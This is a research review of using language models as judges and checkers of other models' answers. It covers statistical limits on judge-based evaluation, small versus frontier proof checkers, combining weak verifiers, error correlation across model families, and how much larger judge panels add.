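Judge verdicts are cheap, so $N$ can be large enough to make the first term very precise. The uncertainty then comes almost entirely from the second term, which is small only if the judge and the experts tend to mark the same answers wrong. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their scores. With the best weighting of the two terms, $n$ expert labels are worth at most

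$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can get more from the same data. They also proved that if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model being tested is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at best double the value of the expert labels, or equivalently halve the number needed, however many verdicts it gives.

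A judge can easily reach high agreement with experts when most of the answers are right. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and three judges each agree with the experts on 900 of the 1,000 answers.

| | Judge that approves everything | Judge with mixed mistakes | Judge that rejects every wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 900 | 850 | 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 50 | 0 |
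| One expert label is worth at most | 1 label | 1.25 labels | 1.8 labels |

The judge that approves everything provides no information, despite its 90% agreement. The judge in the last column would be an excellent filter, because every answer it accepts is right, but it still cannot double the value of an expert label. The theorem therefore limits how well a judge can measure a model's average accuracy, not how many individual errors a checker can catch.

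Without any expert labels, a judge's agreement rate guarantees even less. Dorner and colleagues showed that if a judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, its verdicts alone are certain to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points. For two models 2 points apart, the judge would need to agree with experts more than 99% of the time on both models.

The theorem assumes that every score is either right or wrong, that the experts mark a random sample, and that the method does not use the content of the questions. A judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts faces a similar limit, although Dorner and colleagues proved this only for the correction method described here. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion, so with a judge that makes half as many mistakes, each expert label could be worth up to four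 labels used without the judge.

In practice the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on a set of exam questions and on a benchmark of chat replies. With plain verdicts, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Dividing the questions into groups before sampling rarely did better. The theorem also applies to human judges, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model can't replace experts either.

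The limit does not hold where judging is much easier than answering, or where developers can train a specialised judge. In these cases, a judge that would fail at the task itself may still make far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

In a satisfiability problem, the solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. A Sudoku solution is also easier to check than to find. Lu and colleagues found that checking accuracy was higher, relative to solving accuracy, on these puzzles and on two sets of mathematics problems than on their other tasks.

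Factual questions are no easier to check than to answer, since both take the same knowledge. Lu and colleagues put matrix multiplication in the same group, because their checkers had no easy way to avoid redoing the calculation. A random test can check the product of two very large matrices much faster than multiplying them again, but for the study's 4×4 matrices it would save only about a quarter of the multiplications.

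A small model checker is useful for tasks that code can't check but that are still easier to check than to solve. Checking a mathematical proof written in ordinary language may be one such task. Sudoku and satisfiability are weak arguments for using a small model, since code can check both without error.

Even in checking a proof, finding a possible error and deciding whether it is real and serious can differ in difficulty. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematics. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it was given a possible error and judged whether that error invalidated the solution.

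Their system, OSVerify, uses this difference. One step repeatedly splits the solution into smaller parts and looks for errors in each. A second step classifies every proposed error as false, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if this step classifies any error as substantial often enough over repeated attempts. Nie and colleagues used weak models to simulate cases where problems are beyond the checker's ability.

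The table shows how many invalid solutions each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. "Voting" means the model judged the whole solution many times.

| | Competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with extra training for the second step | 90% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini, voting | 58% | 43% |
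| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 83% | 60% |

Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejection using the known answers, so a developer who has to estimate it may do worse. When they allowed no wrongful rejections, OSVerify with the untrained gpt-oss-120b could not reject any of the competition solutions, because it had judged at least one error in a valid proof to be as serious as any error in the invalid ones. In practical use, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed.

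### Small checkers against recent frontier models

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four smaller downloadable models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged AI-written Olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest gap given the difference in size. The smaller models were also less consistent when judging the same proof three times.

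Most of the difference came from flawed proofs. On average, the smaller models' acceptance rate for these was 13.3 points higher, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, checkers that couldn't solve a problem often rejected right answers. The two studies probably differ because a proof has no short final answer to compare. In the cases Naik and colleagues examined, a small checker either repeated the proof's faulty step and approved it, or invented the missing argument and treated the proof as complete.

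Prompts affected the results more than the choice of model did. One strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because it led the model to reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues then used Anthropic's Claude Code to search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. At least one of 12 prompts led the model to the right error in 137 of the proofs, while the strictest single prompt did so in 108. Checkers tend to fill gaps in a proof, and one prompt uses this habit to find the gaps by asking the checker to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is not trivial.

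Rejecting a proof whenever any of these prompts finds a fault would discard too many correct proofs, so the researchers searched again for a more balanced set. With the new set, a model judges each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts it if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one of the three benchmarks, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models' level. The researchers had used only gpt-oss-120b in the search, so the prompts also worked for models they had not been designed for.

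This is good evidence that small models can check difficult proofs, but the comparison favours them. They had 12 calls per proof, seven of them with specialised prompts, while the frontier models had one. Finding the prompts also took a strong model and several hundred expert-graded proofs, which many developers don't have.

A test on software gave a much less encouraging result. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes formal code about a program so that a proof tool can try to determine whether the program is correct. The researchers ran it with four models, using the same prompts and budget, on 103 correct programs and 103 with bugs.

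| | Correct programs proved correct | Buggy programs "proved" correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 2 |

GPT-5-mini accepted 37% of the buggy programs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6-sol. Haiku accepted very few, but only because most of its formal code failed before reaching the proof step. A model can prove a buggy program correct because it writes the formal version itself, and can presumably misstate what the program does or what it should do.

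The two studies' results probably differ because their checkers had different tasks. Naik and colleagues' checkers read a proof and gave a verdict. In the software test, the checker had to write formal code that passed several automatic tests. Writing such code is hard in itself, so checking loses most of its usual advantage over solving. The weaker models were also given the same prompts as GPT-5.6-sol, whereas much of the small models' success on proofs came from prompts suited to their weaknesses. A developer should therefore consider how much the checker has to produce, as well as how hard the original task was.

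### Combining weak checkers

Several weak checkers can also work together. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 of them. Some are ordinary language models and others are *reward models*, which developers train to score answers. Llama-3.3-70B answered each question 100 times, and Weaver chose one of the answers. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

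| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, one answer | 86.7% |

Weaver achieved about four-fifths of the improvement a perfect checker would have brought, while unweighted averaging achieved almost none. The checkers differed greatly in quality, and unweighted averaging gives a poor checker as much influence as a good one.

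To weight them, Weaver needs to know how accurate each checker is, but it has very few labelled answers. It estimates accuracy from how the checkers' verdicts vary together. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right, and let $d_i$ be checker $i$'s true positive rate minus its false acceptance rate, so that a useless checker has $d_i = 0$. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, the covariance between two checkers' verdicts is

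$$\text{Cov}_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_j$$

Three checkers give three such equations, enough to find all three values of $d$. For example, if half the answers are right and the covariances are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, the values of $d$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, assuming each checker is better than guessing. Weaver solves a larger version of the same problem and uses a small labelled sample, about 1% of the data, to estimate $\pi$.

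Assuming independent mistakes is a serious weakness of the method because language models often share errors. If two checkers make the same mistakes, their verdicts are more correlated than their accuracy justifies, and the method overrates both. It also underrates a third checker that does not share those mistakes, whose verdicts may deserve the most weight. Weaver's results show that the method can still work, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional checker helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

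Weaver also does not show that checkers much weaker than the generator are sufficient. Its largest checker had 72 billion parameters, about as many as the generator, so its checkers were weak mainly in comparison with a perfect one. When the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and only checkers of up to 8 billion parameters, Weaver reached 70.0%, slightly below the 71.6% the larger Llama reached with a simple vote. Weaver also had trouble on a set of very hard competition problems, where few of the generated answers were right.

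Running more than 30 checkers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. On new questions from the same benchmarks, it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the computation to check answers. A very small checker can therefore be enough for a narrow, repeated task once larger models have supplied the judgements it learns from.

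## How much a different model family helps

Gorbett and colleagues found that using a checker from a different model family than the generator's reduced false agreement by about one percentage point at best. A different family is the usual recommendation when choosing among checkers that are capable enough for the task.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

The study used 15 downloadable models: five from the Llama family, five from Qwen, three from Gemma, and one each from OLMo and GPT-J. They ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets with known answers. One dataset contains simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and another contains popular misconceptions. In the other three, the model reads a passage, a sentence or a film review and judges a claim about it. The 15 models make 105 pairs. Two models had no results for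 the film reviews, so the study covers 498 combinations of a pair and a dataset.

Most of the results come from probes, which use a model's internal states to predict whether a claim is true. A *mass-mean* probe compares the state for a claim with the average state for true claims and the average for false ones. A *logistic* probe learns the boundary that best separates the two groups. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so each verdict reflects a model's immediate response to the claim.

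| | Mass-mean probe | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same family | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Error correlation, different families | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, same family | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| False agreement, different families | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across model families than within them with both probes. False agreement fell with one probe but rose slightly with the other. After allowing for chance variation between models, the researchers could rule out a benefit larger than 1.8 points with the mass-mean probe and 0.4 points with the logistic probe.

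The sample is slightly biased against cross-family pairs. OLMo and GPT-J have one model each, so they appear only in those pairs, and both models are less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with just Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They also used the false agreement formula to separate the overlap expected by chance from the extra overlap due to correlation. The figures are percentages of all false claims.

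| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe: chance overlap | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Mass-mean probe: extra from correlation | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Logistic probe: chance overlap | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Logistic probe: extra from correlation | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Correlation accounts for about half of false agreement. With the mass-mean probe, changing family removed about a fifth of the correlated part, or one point overall. With the logistic probe, it removed 0.3 points, but chance overlap rose by the same amount. In a comparison limited to models of similar size, the one-point reduction was no longer statistically significant, though only 72 combinations remained.

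The choice of individual models mattered far more than their family. Across the 498 combinations, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The highest figure comes from the smallest dataset, where a typical pair judged only 62 false claims and one pair's rate could easily be 5 points off. But on the simple facts, rates ranged from 0.6% to 18.4%, which is too wide a range for sampling error to explain.

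The best pairs each included at least one highly accurate model. On some datasets, the pair with the least correlated errors did worse than the best pair because its models made more errors. It jointly accepted 4.9% of false claims on the simple facts, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, and 12.8% on the questions about passages, compared with 6.3%.

The best cross-family pair matched or beat the best same-family pair on four of the five datasets. However, there were 82 cross-family pairs and only 23 same-family pairs, and the best of 82 will usually beat the best of 23 even if family makes no difference. When the researchers shuffled the family labels, most of the advantage remained.

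Chen's figures for newer models suggest that the result also holds for ordinary answers, which matters because few developers use probes as checkers. On the mix of nearly solved benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On the harder benchmark, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. If two models each get 15% of questions wrong, going from 0.40 to 0.38 would lower the share of questions both get wrong from 7.4% to 7.1%. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, where models estimated rough quantities, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

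Some shared errors may come from the rubric rather than the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on marking work against a rubric. It reports that the two kinds of judge make correlated errors, and that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. One possible cause is marking conventions that the rubric never states. If so, buying a judge from another vendor won't help, but a clearer rubric might.

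### Why generated solutions may be different

Lu and colleagues found that verifier gains were largest when the verifier and generator came from different families, which seems to contradict all this. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also found an advantage for other families. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated several candidate solutions to each problem, and the consensus of models from other families selected better ones than DeepSeek-V3.2 did on all seven benchmarks. But that experiment compared several models with one, and that one was the generator itself rather than another model from its family.

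One difference between the experiments is that Gorbett and colleagues took their claims from existing datasets, and neither model saw the other's work, while the checkers that Lu and colleagues tested read another model's answer. That text may be more familiar to a checker from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* measured this effect using four judges from different families, none of which rated its own output. Each judge gave answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than the other three judges gave the same answers. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it per word. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, which is consistent with familiarity causing much of the effect but does not prove it. These judges chose between two answers to open-ended requests, so the result shows favouritism rather than a failure to notice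 errors.

A different family may also help more when the checker reasons in writing. A quick verdict on a fact depends mostly on what a model has learned, and different families learn from much of the same text. A checker that reasons must choose a method too, and two models from the same family might choose the same faulty one. Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning.

The measures differ too. With the mass-mean probe, the figures imply that when one model accepts a false claim, another model from the same family accepts it about 46% of the time and a model from a different family about 43%. Suppose those were false acceptance rates for a generator that is right 80% of the time, and that both checkers accept 90% of right answers. Verifier gain would be 8.7 points with the same-family checker and 9.3 with the different-family one. A family effect of this size would barely change verifier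 gain, so the larger differences Lu and colleagues found need another explanation.

Part of it is probably the mix of generators, since their cross-family averages include many weak ones. *Who Judges Matters* shows how misleading such averages can be. When the researchers held the answers fixed and compared judges, Qwen and Yi showed the same bias toward their own families, 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families instead gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

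An experiment to settle the matter would apply that design to errors. Researchers would collect wrong answers to the same problems from generators in several families and show each one to checkers from every family. The checkers should be about equally good at solving those problems. Researchers would then measure how much more often checkers from the generator's own family accept a given wrong answer than checkers from other families do. The checkers would judge each wrong answer in three forms, with and without reasoning: as a bare claim ("the answer is 25/36"), as the full solution, and as the full solution reworded by an unrelated model.

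If checkers from the same family as the generator were more lenient only towards the original wording, the cause would be familiar text, and rewording answers before checking them would be an easy fix. If the leniency survived rewording, the cause would be faulty reasoning shared within the family, and a checker from another family would be worth using. If the leniency appeared even for bare claims once the checkers could reason, the small effect that Gorbett and colleagues found would be due to switching reasoning off. If same-family checkers were never more lenient, the gains that Lu and colleagues found would have come mainly from the mix of generators.

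### A relative or an outsider

Suppose a generator accepts 20% of false claims, and a developer has two candidate checkers. One is a relative of the generator that accepts 10% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.4. The other is an outsider that accepts 25%, with a correlation of only 0.2. The formula gives

$$\text{relative: } 0.20\times0.10 + 0.4\times0.40\times0.30 = 6.8\%$$

$$\text{outsider: } 0.20\times0.25 + 0.2\times0.40\times0.433 \approx 8.5\%$$

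The relative is the better choice, even though its errors are twice as correlated with the generator's. To match it, the outsider would need a correlation of about 0.10. For 1,000 false claims, the results would be:

| | Relative | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Both models accept the claim | 68 | 85 |
| Only the generator accepts it, so the check exposes the error | 132 | 115 |
| Only the checker accepts it | 32 | 165 |
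| Neither accepts it | 768 | 635 |

The checker from a different family exposes fewer errors and creates more work. In 165 cases it disagrees with a generator that was right, and someone has to resolve those disagreements too. The formula doesn't count disagreements over true claims, which would add to the total.

A checker from a different model family can be somewhat less accurate than one from the same family and still be the better choice, if its correlation is lower. With a correlation of 0.2, it could accept up to about 18% of false claims and still match the same-family checker. That limit assumes that changing family halves the correlation from 0.4, but Gorbett and colleagues measured a drop of about 0.1 with the mass-mean probe. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit would be about 13.5%. If both checkers accepted 10% of false claims, the one from the different family would be better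 at any correlation below 0.4.

It makes sense to choose a pair of models by how often both get the same claim wrong, since neither model family nor accuracy alone determines which pair is best. A developer has to count those claims anyway to calculate the correlation between the models' errors.

### Measuring a pair

For this measurement, the developer needs a labelled sample of their own tasks and test conditions that match real use. The checker should see the generator's answer in the test only if it will see it in real use, and its prompt, tools and reasoning settings should be the same in both. All candidate checkers should see the same evidence, since source files helped even the generator's own model in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The developer then counts the cases where both models are wrong and, if more than one wrong answer is possible, the cases where their wrong answers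 match.

In *ToolGate* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 each answered 478 candidate questions for a benchmark meant to require scientific software, but neither model had the software.

| | Claude failed | Claude solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT failed | 256 | 95 |
| GPT solved | 72 | 55 |

Both models failed on 256 of the 478 questions, or 54%. Independent errors would have produced about 241 shared failures, so the error correlation is only 0.15. The models come from different companies and their errors are nearly independent, but they still failed together this often because the questions were too hard for both. With this many failures, at least 201 had to overlap whatever the correlation. The counts do not record which wrong options the models chose on these multiple-choice questions, so they gave the same wrong answer on at most 54% of them.

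A measured rate also needs a margin of error. If *k* of *n* cases are joint failures, the rate is *q* = *k*/*n*, and a rough 95% interval is

$$q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For GPT and Claude, this interval runs from 49% to 58%. When joint failures are rare, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, is more reliable. Chen's 17 shared failures among 330 mathematics problems give an interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Finding none among 130 science questions was still consistent with a rate of almost 3%, so a developer learns fairly little from seeing no joint failures in a small test.

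Comparing two checkers is harder than measuring one. In a sample of 500 false claims, the relative from the worked example would share about 34 errors with the generator, and the outsider about 42. Only the errors that one checker catches and the other misses help show which is better. Suppose there are 30 of these, and the relative catches 19 and the outsider 11. Two equally good checkers could easily produce that split by chance. The developer would need about 1,800 false claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

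When the generator is already fixed, a developer can compare checkers more cheaply by labelling a batch of the generator's answers once and giving the wrong ones to every candidate. The share that each checker accepts is its false acceptance rate for that generator. The developer doesn't pay to test for joint failures on right answers, where they can't occur. A smaller sample of right answers is enough to show whether a checker rejects too much good work.

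If a developer tests many candidates and picks the one with the best score, that score will probably overstate how good the candidate is, because it is likely to be partly luck. Retesting the candidate on a fresh sample gives a fairer estimate.

### What contradictions reveal without an answer key

When nobody has labels, Gorbett and colleagues' method of pairing each claim with its opposite can still detect some shared errors. The *consistency floor* is the share of pairs where both models accept both claims. It can't exceed the rate of false agreement, which also includes pairs where one or both models *flipped*, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

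Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each pair containing one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model flipped, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. If both flipped, their verdicts contain no contradiction to detect.

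Analyzing the same verdicts differently cannot remove this limit. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, the verdicts would be the same, but a shared error would be a shared right answer. Gorbett and colleagues proved that the floor is the highest minimum the verdicts can guarantee without further assumptions. The verdicts also give a maximum, the share of pairs where both models accept the same claim, but it is too high to be useful. For the models' own yes-or-no answers, this maximum was typically 71–94%, depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was 2–33%.

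The table shows what percentage of false agreement the floor detected.

| | Simple facts | Questions about passages | Whether one sentence follows from another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' yes-or-no answers | 98 | 74 | 71 | 85 |
| The same answers, adjusted for a bias towards yes | 78 | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| Mass-mean probes | 77 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The figures in the top row are high partly because the models answered yes far too often and so frequently accepted both a claim and its opposite. After the researchers raised the threshold for a yes so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, the floor missed more than half of the shared errors on three of the four datasets. It missed even more with the mass-mean probes, which were trained on both claims in each pair and so gave contradictory answers less often. On the questions about passages, both probes flipped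 in 73% of false agreements.

The floor is therefore most useful for careless models. If two capable models have learned the same false date, they will accept it and reject the real one, so the floor will be zero. This means a low floor is no evidence that a pair is safe, although a high one is a good reason to think it isn't.

The method also depends on the two statements in each pair contradicting each other. For example, "the Rhine flows through Germany" and "the Rhine flows through the Netherlands" are both true, so the method would wrongly count two models that accepted both as sharing an error. The researchers left out the dataset of popular misconceptions because they could not have built its pairs without using the answers.

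Even a good floor doesn't show where the remaining shared errors are. Gorbett and colleagues tried several ways to rank the claims that both models accepted, so that a person could review the most doubtful ones. Ranking by the less confident of the two logistic probes needed no extra labels and had an AUROC of 0.77. A detector trained on both models' internal states did no better than one trained on the better model alone. Probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did best, at 0.90, so accuracy was again more useful than a second point of view.

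### Relatives with different names

A developer who wants an unrelated checker can't always tell which models are related. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo was trained partly on text written by Alibaba's Qwen models, though most people would count the two as separate families. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the version that reasons before answering learned from about 2.3 million examples, and at least a third of these contain reasoning written by QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. DeepSeek's R1 wrote others, and a later stage of training used answers from Qwen3-32B. The developers also removed examples that mentioned other model developers, so asking the model about its origins would probably reveal nothing.

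Gorbett and colleagues counted an Olmo 3 model as unrelated to Qwen, but this doesn't explain why they found such a small family effect, because the effect was just as small when they left that model out. The link between Olmo 3 and Qwen does show that different family names don't guarantee that models are unrelated. Similarly, Lu and colleagues counted retrained Qwen models as a DeepSeek family, although the models' full names reveal the link.

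A judge model can favour a model trained on its text more than one from its own family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judge favours a "student" model depending on which model wrote the student's training examples.

| Who wrote the student's training examples | Judge's bias towards the student |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A descendant of the judge, using the same instructions | 19.3% |
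| Another model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but a different series | 2.8% |

A developer who avoided only models with the same brand name could still end up with a student and its teacher.

A student model that picks up its teacher's style doesn't necessarily pick up its mistakes. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with a teacher that cut lists short after the seventh item in 2.25% of its samples. Each student learned to match the teacher's word probabilities under one of two training objectives. *Forward KL* penalises a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write, including its rare mistakes. *Reverse KL* penalises a student for writing things the teacher is unlikely to write, so the student can ignore a rare mistake with little penalty. Students trained with forward KL made the error in 99 of 6,400 samples, about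 two-thirds of the teacher's rate. Those trained with reverse KL never made it in 6,400 samples. A truncated list is a much simpler mistake than a false belief, but the result shows that two models may not share a given error even when one is known to have been trained on the other.

Tests of whether one model was derived from another can't settle the question either. The test in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares two models' weights. It recognises retrained or compressed versions of a model, but it classes a model trained on another's outputs as unrelated, so it would miss the link between Olmo and Qwen. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model and word probabilities from the possible ancestor, but it also tests for derivation, not for similar training. Other methods infer a relationship from how similar two models' outputs are, but *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic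 Membership Inference* (2025) warns that these are not always reliable.

These tests were built to settle questions of ownership, which depend on whether one model was derived from another. A developer choosing a checker needs to know which mistakes the two models share, and can find out by testing both on a labelled sample, even if their common origin is undisclosed.

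## Why more checkers add little

If one checker misses some of the generator's errors, a developer can add more checkers and let them vote. Researchers call such a group a panel or a jury. The vote usually beats a checker picked at random, but because the checkers share errors, most of the benefit comes from the first few, and the best checker alone often does as well as the whole panel.

### Condorcet's theorem

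The hope that panels of checkers will be more accurate goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem, explained in the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

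With three voters who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The total is

$$M = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argued in an earlier paper with the same title (2019) that larger groups are more reliable, but that the premises used to predict near-certainty are unjustified. They also see a tension between assuming that voters are independent and assuming that they are competent. Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures helps to show why. Its programs fail independently only once the input is fixed, and on inputs that defeat most programmers, a typical program does worse than chance. If nine programs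 vote and each independently has a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 10% of the time, and adding more programs makes it even more likely to be wrong.

### Counting effective votes

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For a panel of judges, that smaller number is called the *effective number of votes*.

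Suppose that $k$ judges each err with probability $\varepsilon$, and that the errors of every pair have correlation $\varphi$. One judge's errors have variance $v = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, and the covariance for each pair is $\varphi v$. The average of all $k$ judges' errors therefore has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[kv + k(k-1)\varphi v\right] = \frac{v}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\varphi\right]$$

The average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives

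$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/\varphi$, so the correlation sets a ceiling that no number of similar judges can exceed.

| Number of judges | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.39 | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.6 | 1.05 |

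The last column is close to what a developer gets by polling one model repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94–0.97 within panels of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66–0.71 for a MiniMax model.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, but it does not determine how often a majority is right. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, and no two judges' errors are correlated, their effective number is three. Their majority could still be right anywhere from 73% to 91% of the time, depending on how often all three are right together.

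*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) fills this gap by assuming that each question has its own probability of a right answer, that this probability varies across questions along a curve called a beta distribution, and that the judges are otherwise independent. Under these assumptions, a majority of three becomes steadily less accurate as the correlation rises, until it is no better than one judge. For judges who are right 70% of the time, a correlation of 0.39 lowers the majority's accuracy from 78% to 72%. The paper tested Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on stock-trading calls, where their errors had a correlation of 0.96. A majority vote of independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time, but the actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone.

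### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli calculated the effective number for the nine-model panel described earlier. The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, all with 100 human labels per item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Kohli also used RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is already settled.

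| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Effective votes from ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 | – |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of its best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The nine models were worth about two independent votes on every dataset. The panel beat its best member by only 0.2 points on MNLI, too small a difference to be meaningful, and was clearly worse than its best member on the other datasets. Five judges provided an average of 1.96 effective votes on MNLI, so the last four added only 0.22. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it slightly.

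All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, instead of 9.1%. Changing the wording, reordering the labels and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason in writing lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average panel of seven, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

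These figures are limited by disagreement over the labels. In the first three datasets, the "right" answer is the label people chose most often, but at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the MNLI items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of those no label was chosen by even half the people. Some shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that fewer people chose. The comparison also favours people, because a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer. Kohli estimated the human figures by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, without tracking individuals across items.

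Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearest items, and its second-lowest count was on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on a popular vote.

Newer models give much the same result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models from ten companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on the same three datasets. The panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges were worth. The formula gives average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49.

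The count depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues also measured how well the models' votes reproduced how people had split between the labels. On that measure, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset.

Choosing panel members well improved accuracy more than adding members did. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven judges on these datasets and one other. The best panel was never the one made up of the most accurate models. Replacing one or two of those models with lower-ranked ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.7 to 2.7 points, because the top models had mostly voted the same way. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so some of that gain is probably luck.

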